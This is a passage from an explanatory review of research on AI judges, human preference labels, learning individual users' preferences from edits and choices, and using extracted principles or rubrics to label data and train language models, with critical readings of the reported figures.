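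A processing error that reversed the human labels would explain the apparent human preference for shorter comments. The paper gives no direct sign of such an error, but Oh and colleagues studied the same academic forum and found the opposite preference, with the longer comment winning about 58% of the time. GPT-4o agreed with 82% of their labels. Reversed labels would also explain the odd finding that Reddit users rated automated replies pointing to outside resources highly.

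This evidence isn't conclusive, because the two studies may have used different pairs and the agreement figures in PROFILE also look strange. Five quite different models all scored between 84.4% and 84.6% on the academic forum, including three that barely beat chance on the summaries. AI judges can also do worse than chance when the labels are correct. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 open-weight judges on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the answer that looks better is deliberately the worse one, and the judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time. Even on this adversarial data, their agreement was much closer to 50% than GPT-5.1's result. Until someone checks the labels, it is safer not to rely on the findings about academic and legal advice.

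### Separating noise from criteria

Two annotators can disagree because they have different standards or because one applies their shared standards inconsistently. These causes are hard to tell apart using preference pairs, especially with one label per pair. Kitch and Shah instead used peer reviews, in which each reviewer scores a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and gives an overall rating from 1 to 10. They compared about 27,800 human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, with about as many from each of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

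For each kind of reviewer, the paper estimates a function from the three scores to the overall rating, assuming only that a higher score never lowers the rating. The error that remains under the best such function measures inconsistency, and the distance between the human and AI functions measures the difference in criteria. The paper reports both as squared errors, and the table gives their square roots, in rating points.

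| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inconsistency | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Difference from the human function | 1.0 | 2.3 | – |

Llama was about as inconsistent as the human reviewers, but it turned the same three scores into very different ratings from theirs. GPT-4o was more consistent than the human reviewers and rated more like them than Llama did, though not identically. The human inconsistency figure covers thousands of reviewers with their own standards, so it doesn't mean that each of them was erratic.

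"Difference in criteria" also includes differences in leniency here. If GPT-4o weighed the three scores exactly as people do and then added one point to every rating, the difference would still be 1.0, though the extra point would cancel out when a judge compares two papers. The method also starts from each reviewer's own scores, so it can't detect an AI reviewer that considers a flawed proof sound. Kitch and Shah say the analysis isn't comprehensive enough to draw conclusions.

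### Replacing human labels with AI ones

A consistent AI judge makes preference data easier to predict, and a reward model can learn the judge's criteria from fewer labels. But collecting more labels from that judge only gives a more precise estimate of its criteria, which may differ from those of human annotators. Using a panel of AI judges helps less than one would expect, because the judges mostly disagree with human annotators on the same pairs.

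A sensible first step is to have people and the AI judge label the same few hundred pairs, then compare how strongly each favors particular traits as well as how often they agree overall. Where they differ on a trait, the developer can keep using human labels for the pairs that involve it, or instruct the judge about it. Oh and colleagues tested such instructions on 200 pairs of summaries. Telling the Tülu model that coherence wasn't the main sign of quality raised its agreement with people from 52.9% to 57.8%, or by about ten pairs. A similar attempt with Mixtral raised agreement by fewer than three pairs, so instructing the judge is promising but not yet reliable.

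Before correcting a judge, though, the developer has to decide whether the human labels are better, which the comparison alone can't show. LLMBar has an independent answer because its designers deliberately made one response worse, and the AI judges were wrong. Always picking the shorter response would have been right 79.9% of the time. Mukherjee and Sitaram also trained a small classifier on the judges' internal activations. It predicted the correct label 84.6% of the time, or 68.6% after they removed the influence of length, formatting and other surface features. The models therefore contained relevant information that their verdicts didn't reflect. This is consistent with AI judges following simple rules, but it doesn't show how they reached their verdicts.

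On refusals, by contrast, a developer with a strict safety policy might prefer the labels of GPT-5.1 or Claude, because Chatbot Arena voters often rejected responses that refused. For empathy and concreteness, no policy or fact-check is likely to give a general answer about whose labels to prefer. Someone whose father has just died may want sympathy from a chatbot one day and a list of funeral arrangements the next.

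## Learning one person's preferences as written rules

A user's past choices might show how much sympathy they want from a chatbot, which no general rule can settle. Learning from one person avoids pooling people who disagree, but it leaves very little data. With only 12 choices, about one in 50 rules that predict no better than chance will still match at least 10 of them. One person also wants different things in different settings, and a dozen examples may include only one or two from each.

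On the other hand, users reveal more about their preferences than annotators do. A preference label records only which response won, whereas a user who deletes the opening line of a draft shows exactly which words they didn't want. Users make these edits for their own purposes, so nobody has to pay for labels. Edits still need interpreting, because the same person might delete a line for being too chatty or for being wrong.

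A written preference can go into the prompt of an unchanged model, and the user can read and change it. A developer could instead fine-tune a separate model on each user's edits, but Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, argue that this would be expensive for millions of users, and that fine-tuning can undo the assurance provided by safety tests before the model's release.

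### Three emails

Suppose Ana has an assistant draft her emails. The first draft tells her team that a meeting has moved, and she deletes "I hope you are all well". "Keep emails short" and "leave out pleasantries" would both explain the edit. In a second draft, which asks a colleague for the March budget, she deletes a similar greeting but adds two long sentences about the figures she needs. Her version is longer than the draft, which counts against "keep emails short", while "leave out pleasantries" fits both edits.

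The third draft is for a new customer. The assistant follows the rule and goes straight to business, and Ana adds "I hope the new office is working out". The rule applied to colleagues but not to customers, which the assistant couldn't have known because Ana had previously edited only emails to colleagues. The assistant might have written a better draft of this email without the rule.

### One stored preference per draft

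Gao and colleagues call their general set-up PRELUDE. In each round, the assistant receives a context, such as a request and some notes, guesses the user's preference, and writes a draft $y_t$. The user edits it into $y'_t$, and the assistant's cost is the edit distance between the two:

$$\text{total cost} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_{\text{edit}}(y_t, y'_t)$$

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The distance for Ana's first edit is six if we count words, though the paper counts tokens. The assistant is tested on every draft and then learns from it, so there is no separate training period.

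The CIPHER algorithm aims to reduce how much the user has to edit. It converts the new context into an embedding and finds the most similar past contexts, each stored with a preference. A language model merges those preferences into one description, which is added to the assistant's prompt for writing the draft. If the user then makes a substantial edit, the model writes a preference that would explain it, and CIPHER stores this with the new context. If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the description it just used. Otherwise, the model would have to infer a preference from an almost unedited draft and would wrongly conclude that the user had none. CIPHER makes at most three extra language model calls per draft.

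After Ana's third email, CIPHER would have one preference about greeting customers and two about skipping greetings. It should retrieve the right one for her next email to a customer, but only if the embedding places emails to customers close together. An email asking a customer about a budget might be closest to the earlier email about the March budget, and CIPHER would then leave out the greeting again.

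Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarising documents and on writing emails from notes, with 200 rounds of each. GPT-4 played the user, whose preferences depended on where the document came from. Summaries of Wikipedia pages had to be brief, with bullet points in parallel structure, while summaries of news articles had to read like playful stories for young children. The assistant didn't know the source. GPT-4 first checked whether a draft fitted the preference and edited it only if it didn't. Without this check, GPT-4 changed every draft, including the ones that already fitted.

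CIPHER had the lowest total edit distance of the methods compared on both tasks. Its descriptions also resembled the true preferences, although the test was lenient. A description counted as correct if it was closer to the true preference than to the preferences for the other sources. Random matching would succeed 20% of the time on summaries, which had five sources, and 25% on emails, which had four. For Wikipedia pages, a description that mentioned only bullet points would probably count as correct, even though the true preference also included brevity.

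The experiment also suited the algorithm. The simulated user's preferences depended on the type of document, which an embedding represents well, and they stayed the same for all 200 rounds. GPT-4 both made the edits and interpreted them, which may have made them easier to interpret than a real person's. Real users also correct facts, and when hurried they may send a mediocre draft unedited. CIPHER would then treat the preference description used to write that draft as confirmed.

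Edit distance is also only a rough measure of effort. Deleting a 100-word paragraph takes a second but adds at least 100 to the distance, while replacing one wrong figure adds very little and may take ten minutes of checking.

### Constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users

Findeis and colleagues had a harder task because they had only choices to learn from. They extracted constitutions of three principles from the votes of two Chatbot Arena users, whom they picked because their preferences differed. They changed the proposer's prompt to forbid generic rules and ask for ones tied to the topic of the samples. They also told the AI judge to choose at random when no rule applied, rather than follow its own opinion. The table gives averages over six runs, with GPT-4o as the judge.

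| Judge uses... | User A's 12 choices | User B's 9 choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User A's constitution | 93.1% | 79.6% |
| User B's constitution | 83.3% | 94.4% |
| No constitution | 83.3% | 88.9% |

Each constitution did best on its owner's choices. User B's constitution predicted User A's choices exactly as well as the default judge did, while User A's constitution did worse than the default judge on User B's choices. Findeis and colleagues conclude that the constitutions capture individual differences.

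The differences are tiny, though. On average, User A's constitution got about one more choice right than the default judge, and User B's got half a choice more. In three of the six runs, User B's constitution did no better than the default judge. The researchers also tested each constitution on the votes used to generate it.

One of User A's constitutions favours responses that give context about the word "plagiarism", and another favours responses that get the historical timeline of The Beatles right. Such rules can reproduce the vote they came from but don't help with most other questions. User B's principles look more like lasting tastes. All three of User B's constitutions in the paper favour responses that avoid abrupt or incomplete endings, which could apply to any story. But nearly everyone dislikes a story that stops halfway, so this principle may reflect a few faulty responses more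 than User B's own taste.

The scores on the other user's choices are suspiciously high. User B's rules are mostly about stories, and User A seems to have asked about puns, plagiarism and The Beatles. If the judge chose at random whenever the rules didn't apply, it should often have been guessing, but it scored 83.3%, the same as with no constitution. It was probably still following its own preferences, which would also explain much of the 93.1%.

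A fairer test would leave out one vote, extract a constitution from the rest, predict the missing vote, and repeat this for all 21 votes. At the paper's estimate of about $1.10 per run, that would cost around $23. The test could detect a large advantage over the default judge, but 21 predictions are too few to establish an advantage of one or two correct predictions.

### Adjusting a shared model for one person

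Another way to cope with so little data is to start from what other people prefer. Movva and colleagues did this with the SAE features they had found in Community Alignment, where many annotators labelled enough conversations to study individually. They first looked for features on which annotators differ, by giving each annotator $a$ a separate weight for feature $j$ and assuming that these weights follow a normal distribution:

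$$\beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j,\, \tau_j^2)$$

$\beta_j$ is the average weight, and $\tau_j$ measures how much annotators vary around it. The 18% in the table is the researchers' estimate, and the other percentages follow from the same distribution.

| Feature of the response | Average weight | Spread | Annotators leaning the other way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
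| Drafted text without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Concrete, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| No discussion of food | 0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

Prose divides annotators far more than anything else. Food, in the last row, shows why the spread matters as well as the percentage. Many annotators fall on either side of zero, but their weights are so small that hardly anyone's choices depend on it. The ranking of features by spread is fairly stable. When Movva and colleagues split the annotators into two random halves, the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.77.

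They then fitted a shared model to annotators with few labels. For each of the other annotators, they used up to 16 conversations to adjust that person's weight for prose. With 16 conversations, the AUC on the person's remaining conversations rose by 1.1%, a statistically significant but small gain. One weight can affect only pairs whose responses differ in their use of prose, and most people are close enough to the average that the shared model already suits them.

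The estimate adjusts slowly because the average acts as a prior, a starting value that new choices have to outweigh. For example, suppose an annotator starts at −0.37, with the spread of 0.42 from the table, and no other feature matters. If two responses differ by one standard deviation in their use of prose and the annotator picks the one with more prose, the estimate moves only to −0.27. It becomes positive after five such choices in a row, or three if the responses differ by twice as much. This helps explain why, with only a few conversations per person, the gains were larger when the researchers picked the conversations with the biggest differences in prose than when they picked at random.

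Movva and colleagues adjusted only formatting, not attitudes such as those toward sustainability, so that the system wouldn't learn to echo a person's attitudes. They accept that an opaque model that could adapt everything might predict choices better.

### Letting people correct the model

*From Weights to Words* adds the users' own corrections. A language model generates five reasons for each option in 100 pairs, then condenses these 1,000 reasons into ten named dimensions. The dimensions include emotional depth, humour and action for films, and privacy, social harmony and moral integrity for moral dilemmas.

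The model then compares options on each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns the comparisons into scores. For each dimension, a regression finds the direction in the embedding space that best matches the scores, so the system can score a new film on all ten dimensions from its embedding alone.

A person's preferences are ten weights, $\theta$, which the system chooses to minimise

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \sigma\big((2y_t - 1)\, u_t^{\top}\theta\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar{\theta}\rVert^2$$

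Here $u_t$ holds the differences between the two options on the ten dimensions, and $y_t$ is 1 if the person chose the first option and 0 otherwise. The first term favours weights that explain the choices, the second favours small weights, and the third favours weights close to $\bar{\theta}$, which summarises the person's corrections. The parameter $\mu$ sets the strength of the third term.

People make corrections by responding to three statements shown after each choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity" or "You aren't into action intensity". The statements cover the dimensions on which the options differ most. In one version, people affirm or remove each statement. In another, they pick one of five levels, which for films run from "prefer to skip" to "love". For each dimension, $\bar{\theta}$ is the average of the levels a person accepted, with removed statements counting as zero.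 If someone affirms a liking for humour three times at the same level and removes it once, the average is three quarters of that level. The system then rescales these averages to match the size of the weights it inferred from the choices.

The researchers tested the method in two pre-registered experiments. In one, 450 people chose the more ethical or understandable action in 20 moral dilemmas. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch, also 20 times. About a third of each group saw no statements, a third could affirm or remove them, and a third picked levels. To measure accuracy, the researchers predicted each choice from the person's other choices.

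The first row of the table covers people who saw no statements and compares the ten named dimensions with ten random directions in the embedding. The other two rows cover everyone else and compare the named dimensions with and without the corrections. Accuracy gains are in percentage points. Participants also compared two summaries of their preferences on a six-point scale and rated one prediction from each model. Positive numbers mean that results were better with the named dimensions than with the random directions, or better with the corrections than without them.

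| | Dilemmas: accuracy | Dilemmas: summary | Dilemmas: prediction | Films: accuracy | Films: summary | Films: prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named dimensions | +8.1 | – | +1.46 | +6.8 | – | +2.17 |
| Affirm or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 | +0.43 | −0.7 | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Pick a level | +2.3 | +0.64 | +0.81 | +2.6 | +1.37 | +0.52 |

Every difference is statistically significant except the −0.7. A gain of 8.1 points is between one and two more correct predictions over 20 choices. Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, though. Ten unnamed principal components did about as well as the named dimensions on films and somewhat worse on dilemmas. So the names are useful mainly because people can read them, and using them doesn't seem to reduce accuracy.

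At best, the corrections added about one more correct prediction in 20. They helped most when the system had only a few choices to learn from, and less as it got more. Even under ideal conditions, 20 choices leave much uncertain. The researchers also simulated people who could affirm or remove statements and whose choices followed the model except for some noise. On dilemmas, the named dimensions predicted 59.0% of these simulated choices without corrections and 62.7% with them.

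The gains also depend on how much weight the system gives the corrections. For the figures above, the researchers tuned the settings on some participants and measured accuracy on others. The settings they had used during the experiment gave the corrections too much weight. With those settings, corrections added 1.8 and 1.1 points on dilemmas and 0.1 and 0.5 on films, and only the 1.8-point gain was significant. The researchers recommend a pilot with about 50 people before using the method in a new domain.

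Participants rated the summaries and predictions from those live settings. On films, they clearly preferred the corrected summaries, even though the corrections had hardly improved the predictions. They may have recognised statements they had just endorsed, or the summaries may have described tastes that 20 choices were too few to reveal. Participants also rated the corrected model's predictions higher, which is some evidence for the second explanation, but each person rated only one prediction from each model. Someone's approval of a profile is therefore a poor substitute for checking its predictions.

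Neither experiment tested choices between chatbot responses, which are the ones a chatbot developer cares about. When the researchers applied the method to chatbot responses, 15 dimensions captured only about 6% of the variation between them, while ten dimensions captured about 15% for dilemmas and films. The dimensions for chatbot responses also overlapped more. The researchers didn't run an experiment with people on chatbot responses, so corrections might be either less or more helpful for them.

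### Wrong, conflicting and outdated rules

The easiest way to correct a rule that overgeneralises from one edit is to let the user read it. If Ana sees "keep emails short" after her first edit, she can replace it before it spoils another draft. A user who finds a rule about The Beatles in a personal constitution can delete it just as quickly.

When Ana's preferences differ between contexts, she needs to be able to add the context to the rule, as in "leave out pleasantries in emails to colleagues". Removing "leave out pleasantries" would restore the greeting for colleagues as well as customers, and picking a level between "like" and "prefer to skip" would suit neither. CIPHER stores each preference with its context, which should help, but it then merges the preferences it retrieves. If two are against greetings and one is in favour, the merged description might recommend a very short greeting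 for everyone.

Outdated rules are harder to notice. Gao and colleagues recognise that preferences change over time, but CIPHER selects past contexts by similarity rather than date, and never deletes any. Suppose Ana has 20 stored preferences for formal emails to colleagues when she decides to be more casual. If all the contexts are equally similar, the old preferences will outnumber the new ones in a typical search until she has corrected another 20 drafts. Giving recent edits more weight would help CIPHER adapt sooner, but it could discard the only example of something she writes once a year. She could delete the old preferences herself, but after 200 drafts there would be 200 to read, so a short summary with a date beside each rule would be more practical.

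Some wrong rules go uncorrected because the user never edits the drafts that follow them. If an assistant decides that Ana likes lists and always writes them, she may accept them without ever seeing the paragraphs she would have preferred. The assistant could give her the choice by occasionally writing a draft that departs from the rule.

Corrections can be wrong too. Ana might write "always be formal with customers" and then keep loosening the formal drafts, but she may want to be more formal than she manages to be when she is busy. It would be better for the assistant to show her the instruction next to a few of the edits and ask which it should follow than to learn from the edits and ignore the instruction.

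## Labelling data and training models with extracted principles

A developer can use a constitution to label thousands of new pairs and train a model on them, whereas a rule about one person's emails affects only that person's drafts. The developer collects a few hundred human choices, extracts principles from them, and removes or rewrites any that a model shouldn't learn. An AI judge then applies the edited list to new pairs. The developer can also skip the labels and reward the model during training for each principle it follows.

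Extracted principles mainly save human labour. If 200 human labels yield a usable list, the judge can label the next 10,000 pairs without annotators. When the developer's policy changes, editing a sentence and rerunning the judge takes much less work than collecting new human choices.

The new labels carry over preferences from both the annotators and the judge, so a preference can persist after the developer deletes the principle that describes it. Suppose annotators picked the longer response 60% of the time, and the developer deletes "select the longer response". The remaining principles decide 60% of the new pairs, and they still favour the longer response in 60% of those because longer responses tend to be more detailed. No principle applies to the other pairs, and the judge's own bias leads it to pick the longer response in 65% of them. The longer response is therefore preferred in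 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 65% = 62% of the new labels, slightly more than the annotators' 60%.

### Improving the principles

When Henneking and Beger ran the original ICAI algorithm, one of the principles it produced was "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq" (a hot sauce). In their first revision, they prompt the proposer for more general principles and keep the principle closest to the centre of each cluster instead of a random one.

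The second revision also changes the proposer's input. Three embedding models, one each for content, style and sentiment, represent the difference between the two responses in a pair, and k-means clusters these differences. The proposer then gets three pairs from one cluster and suggests principles that fit all three. The table shows the percentage of test labels that a judge reproduced with each constitution.

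| Test data | Test pairs | Original | First revision | Second revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF with planted principles | 50 | 92.0 | 94.0 | 93.0 |
| UltraFeedback, clear differences only | 500 | 71.2 | 73.8 | 76.2 |
| Ordinary HH-RLHF harmlessness pairs | 500 | 60.65 | 60.55 | 60.75 |

Henneking and Beger report improvements in all three settings, but the best gain in the first row is one pair out of 50, and the last row has almost no gain. The five-point gain on UltraFeedback is more promising, though they report no repeated extractions. Giving the proposer UltraFeedback's numerical ratings raised the first revision's accuracy from 73.8% to 76.8%. This change is much simpler than the clustering and helped as much.

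They also tested whether a constitution improves a chatbot's answers, but by prompting a model rather than training one. They put the constitution in the prompt of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and told the model that its answers would be evaluated by those rules. GPT-4 Turbo then compared these answers with the model's ordinary ones.

Henneking and Beger tried one constitution from the planted-principles data and one from UltraFeedback, and each won 46.7% of 92 comparisons. The answers were shorter, and adjusting for length changed the win rates to 52.7% and 48.5%. The unadjusted figures have a standard error of about five points, so this test can't show whether either constitution helped or hurt. They conclude that it is still unclear whether prompting with a constitution can replace fine-tuning.

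### Rules as an extra reward

In *AutoRule*, Wang and Xiong (2025) trained a model using rules extracted from UltraFeedback and compared it with one whose reward came only from a reward model trained on the same dataset. They had DeepSeek-R1 reason about why the winner was better in 256 pairs, extract rules from its reasoning, and merge the duplicates, which left 25 rules. During reinforcement learning, a small Llama model checked each response against every rule, and each rule the response satisfied added 0.4 to its reward. The rest of the reward came from the reward model, which had learned from about 33,000 pairs, so the rules supplemented those labels.

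The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, in percent.

| Reward during training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | 16.1 | 15.1 |
| Reward model, with a length penalty | 12.5 | 16.2 |
| Reward model, with settings tuned to limit length | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Reward model and rules | 21.6 | 16.5 |
| Reward model and rules, followed concisely | 18.6 | 21.6 |

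Wang and Xiong's headline result is a 28.6% relative improvement, from 16.8% to 21.6% in the last column. But they had written part of the checking prompt by hand, so that a response got credit for a rule only if it also followed it concisely. Without that condition, the length-controlled win rate was 16.5%, no better than the best baseline. (The headings in the paper's table for this test seem to be swapped, so the figures here follow the order of its main results.)

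The extracted rules did raise the ordinary win rate, probably by making answers longer. One rule calls for "comprehensive details without requiring follow-ups". The length penalty didn't help much by itself either, so the benefit may come from combining the rules with pressure to be brief. A run that rewarded only conciseness, with the same checking model, would help settle this. Checking the rules also increased training time to 15 hours, compared with four for the reward model alone.

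### Seventy pairs or 26 million?

Other researchers give an AI judge a list of extracted criteria, usually called a rubric, and use the judge in place of a conventional reward model. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, extracted their criteria from only 70 preference pairs. For each pair, a language model writes criteria that explain the choice, then checks whether a judge using them picks the preferred response. If the judge doesn't, the model revises the criteria, up to ten times.

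The next step selects a varied set from all the candidates. With the embeddings of the chosen criteria as the columns of a matrix $E$, it adds criteria one at a time to increase

$$C = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}E^{\top}E\right)$$

where $|R|$ is the number of criteria and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. $C$ is larger when the embeddings point in different directions. A near-copy adds little variety but still increases $|R|$, so it can lower the total, and selection stops when additions no longer help. This left about 60 criteria, which a language model grouped under five headings.

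The formula avoids duplicates but doesn't measure accuracy. A criterion about hot sauce could score well because it differs from all the others, even if it applied to only one pair.

| Evaluator | RewardBench 2 | Average of four benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B judge, no criteria | 74.4% | 81.8% |
| The same judge, a hand-written prompt from Arena-Hard | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| The same judge, ICAI principles | 79.7% | 84.5% |
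| The same judge, criteria from the 70 pairs | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| Skywork reward model of the same size | 78.2% | 82.0% |

Skywork's developers trained their model on 26 million pairs, and Xie and colleagues describe their use of 70 pairs as a 370,000-fold reduction in data. That figure overstates what those pairs contributed, because the judge already matched Skywork on average before it received any criteria. Criteria from the pairs added less than three points, and ICAI principles added nearly as much. A reward model trained on the same source of labels would have been a better comparison.

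The Qwen3-8B judge averaged 84.6% with criteria from human labels and 84.4% with criteria from GPT-4's labels. Xie and colleagues interpret this similarity as robustness. It could also mean that the criteria are general advice about judging well and contain little specific to either set of annotators.

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used far more data, about 35,700 pairs by Xie and colleagues' count, because it trained a model to write a new rubric for every prompt. A language model compares the preferred and rejected responses and writes two kinds of criteria: hard rules from the user's request, such as a paragraph limit, and broader principles. The researchers keep a rubric only if the same language model reproduces the label when using it. They then train a model to write rubrics from the prompt alone, and a judge that uses those rubrics.

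The resulting 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 70.1% across their benchmarks, compared with 57.7% for the same model without this training and 61.7% for the best rival of similar size. The rival had learned from different data, so the gap could come from the data as much as from the rubrics. For the science and medical prompts, Liu and colleagues had existing reward models choose the best and worst responses, so those rubrics explain the reward models' choices rather than people's. They acknowledge that biases in the source data and models may carry over.

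Both groups then used their judges to label new pairs and fine-tuned the same chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the labels. The figures are percentage win rates, adjusted for style or length.

| Source of the labels | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback's original labels | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| A Skywork reward model | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| The *OpenRubrics* judge | 53.1 | 41.3 |
| The judge with criteria from 70 pairs | 57.0 | 42.2 |

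Labels from judges with rubrics did well on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, and about as well as Skywork's on AlpacaEval. Both papers took the first two rows from an earlier study, and neither table includes labels from the paper's own judge without rubrics. The results are therefore decent evidence that the labels are useful, but they don't show how much the rubrics contributed.

*C2* (2026) has a more suitable baseline. It trains a judge on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs with both helpful and misleading rubrics, and compares it with a judge trained on the same pairs without rubrics. The C2 judge based on Qwen3-8B averaged 78.5%, which matched the baseline judge when the baseline received rubrics from a model four times as large. The comparison still isn't perfectly even, because most pairs appear three times in C2's training data, once without a rubric and once with each kind.

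### Keeping preferences stable during training

Developers often train models in rounds. In each round, the model writes new responses, a judge labels them, and the model learns from the labels. A small preference can grow with each round. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by keeping the mix of reasons behind the labels constant.

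The method starts from a fixed list of 25 features, five each for style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. For each of 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, GPT-4o picks the feature in each group that most likely explains the label. Small classifiers then learn to predict these features from the prompt alone. Before each round, the method adjusts the predictions to match the original proportions. If clarity was the style feature in 40% of the original pairs, it is also the style feature for 40% of the 5,000 new prompts. GPT-4o turns the features into instructions that the model follows when writing its responses.

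The table shows results for a Mistral 7B model after four rounds. The win rate is length-controlled, from AlpacaEval.

| Method | Win rate | Average length in characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary rounds, model labels its own responses | 14.2% | 2,412 |
| Ordinary rounds, reward model labels them | 13.1% | 1,709 |
| Features assigned at random | 11.6% | 1,211 |
| Predicted features, no adjustment | 12.5% | 1,226 |
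| Predicted features, adjusted to the original mix | 15.2% | 1,187 |

The first row is the closest comparison, because it starts from the same 10,000 labels and uses the same training method. Feature preservation halved the length of the answers and won slightly more often. According to GPT-4o's classification of the responses, it also kept the mix of features close to the first trained model's, while both ordinary methods moved the mix away from it.

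On a test of whether the model's internal preferences match human labels, accuracy rose from 47% to 73% for harmlessness and from 63% to 81% for honesty. With the other methods, accuracy fell on both. The test only measures which of two given responses the model favours, so a model that scores well can still write something harmful.

Answers were almost as short with random features as with the full method, so varying the instructions probably controls length even without matching the original mix. Matching the mix seems to matter more for the win rate.

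"Debiasing" here means preventing drift. If the original labels favour flattery, the method will tend to preserve that too. Kim and colleagues describe UltraFeedback's labels as human preferences, but the labels come from GPT-4's scores, so the method may preserve GPT-4's preferences. They warn that a fixed list of features can't remove every bias. For example, a model could start mentioning goblins more often without affecting any of the 25 features.

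### Checks before reuse

After deleting a principle, the developer should check that the deletion changed the labels. The judge can label a few hundred pairs with the full list and again with the edited one, and the developer can compare how often the unwanted trait wins. Xie and colleagues measure a criterion's contribution in a similar way, as the accuracy lost by removing it from the set $R$:

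$$\text{contribution}(r) = \text{accuracy}(R) - \text{accuracy}(R \setminus \{r\})$$

Removing one of two nearly identical principles may change almost nothing, so it is better to remove overlapping principles together. Some principles need a condition instead of deletion. Henneking and Beger note that annotators may want long answers to coding questions and short ones elsewhere. Their method can't extract this distinction, but an editor can add it by hand.

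The edited list also needs testing on the kinds of prompts the developer will use it for, since held-out pairs from the original dataset may be too similar to the training pairs. On one benchmark, Xie and colleagues' criteria, which came from general conversations, raised a judge's accuracy by 6.6 points on chat and about two on code, but hardly changed it on one of the two safety categories. A few hundred new human labels, spread across the intended uses, would reveal gaps like this.

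A default judge, given the same prompt without the constitution, should label the new pairs too. Suppose the two judges disagree on 800 of 10,000 pairs. The constitution has changed 8% of the labels, and whether it helped depends only on those 800 pairs. If people label 100 of them at random and prefer the constitutional judge's label 65 times, the constitution is probably an improvement. If they prefer it 50 times, the developer could drop the constitution and get labels of about the same quality.

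Testing an irrelevant list as well is especially useful when a rubric writer and a judge are trained together to predict labels, as in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). A judge trained this way could predict well while making little use of the rubric.

The last check is on the trained model, which learns from whole responses and so can pick up traits that no principle mentions. The developer can train a second model on the default judge's labels, give both models the same prompts, and have a proposer that hasn't seen the constitution look for differences between their responses. Comparing each model with the original would also reveal habits that both acquired.

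Some of these habits may come from applying a rule too broadly. One of Wang and Xiong's rules recommends professional consultation "when relevant", and a model rewarded for following it might add that advice even to recipes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) looks for such problems during training by comparing pairs of new responses and adding criteria as needed. It reports gains of up to eight points over training with human-written rubrics alone. Someone should still read the added criteria, since they can introduce new biases after the developer has approved the original list.
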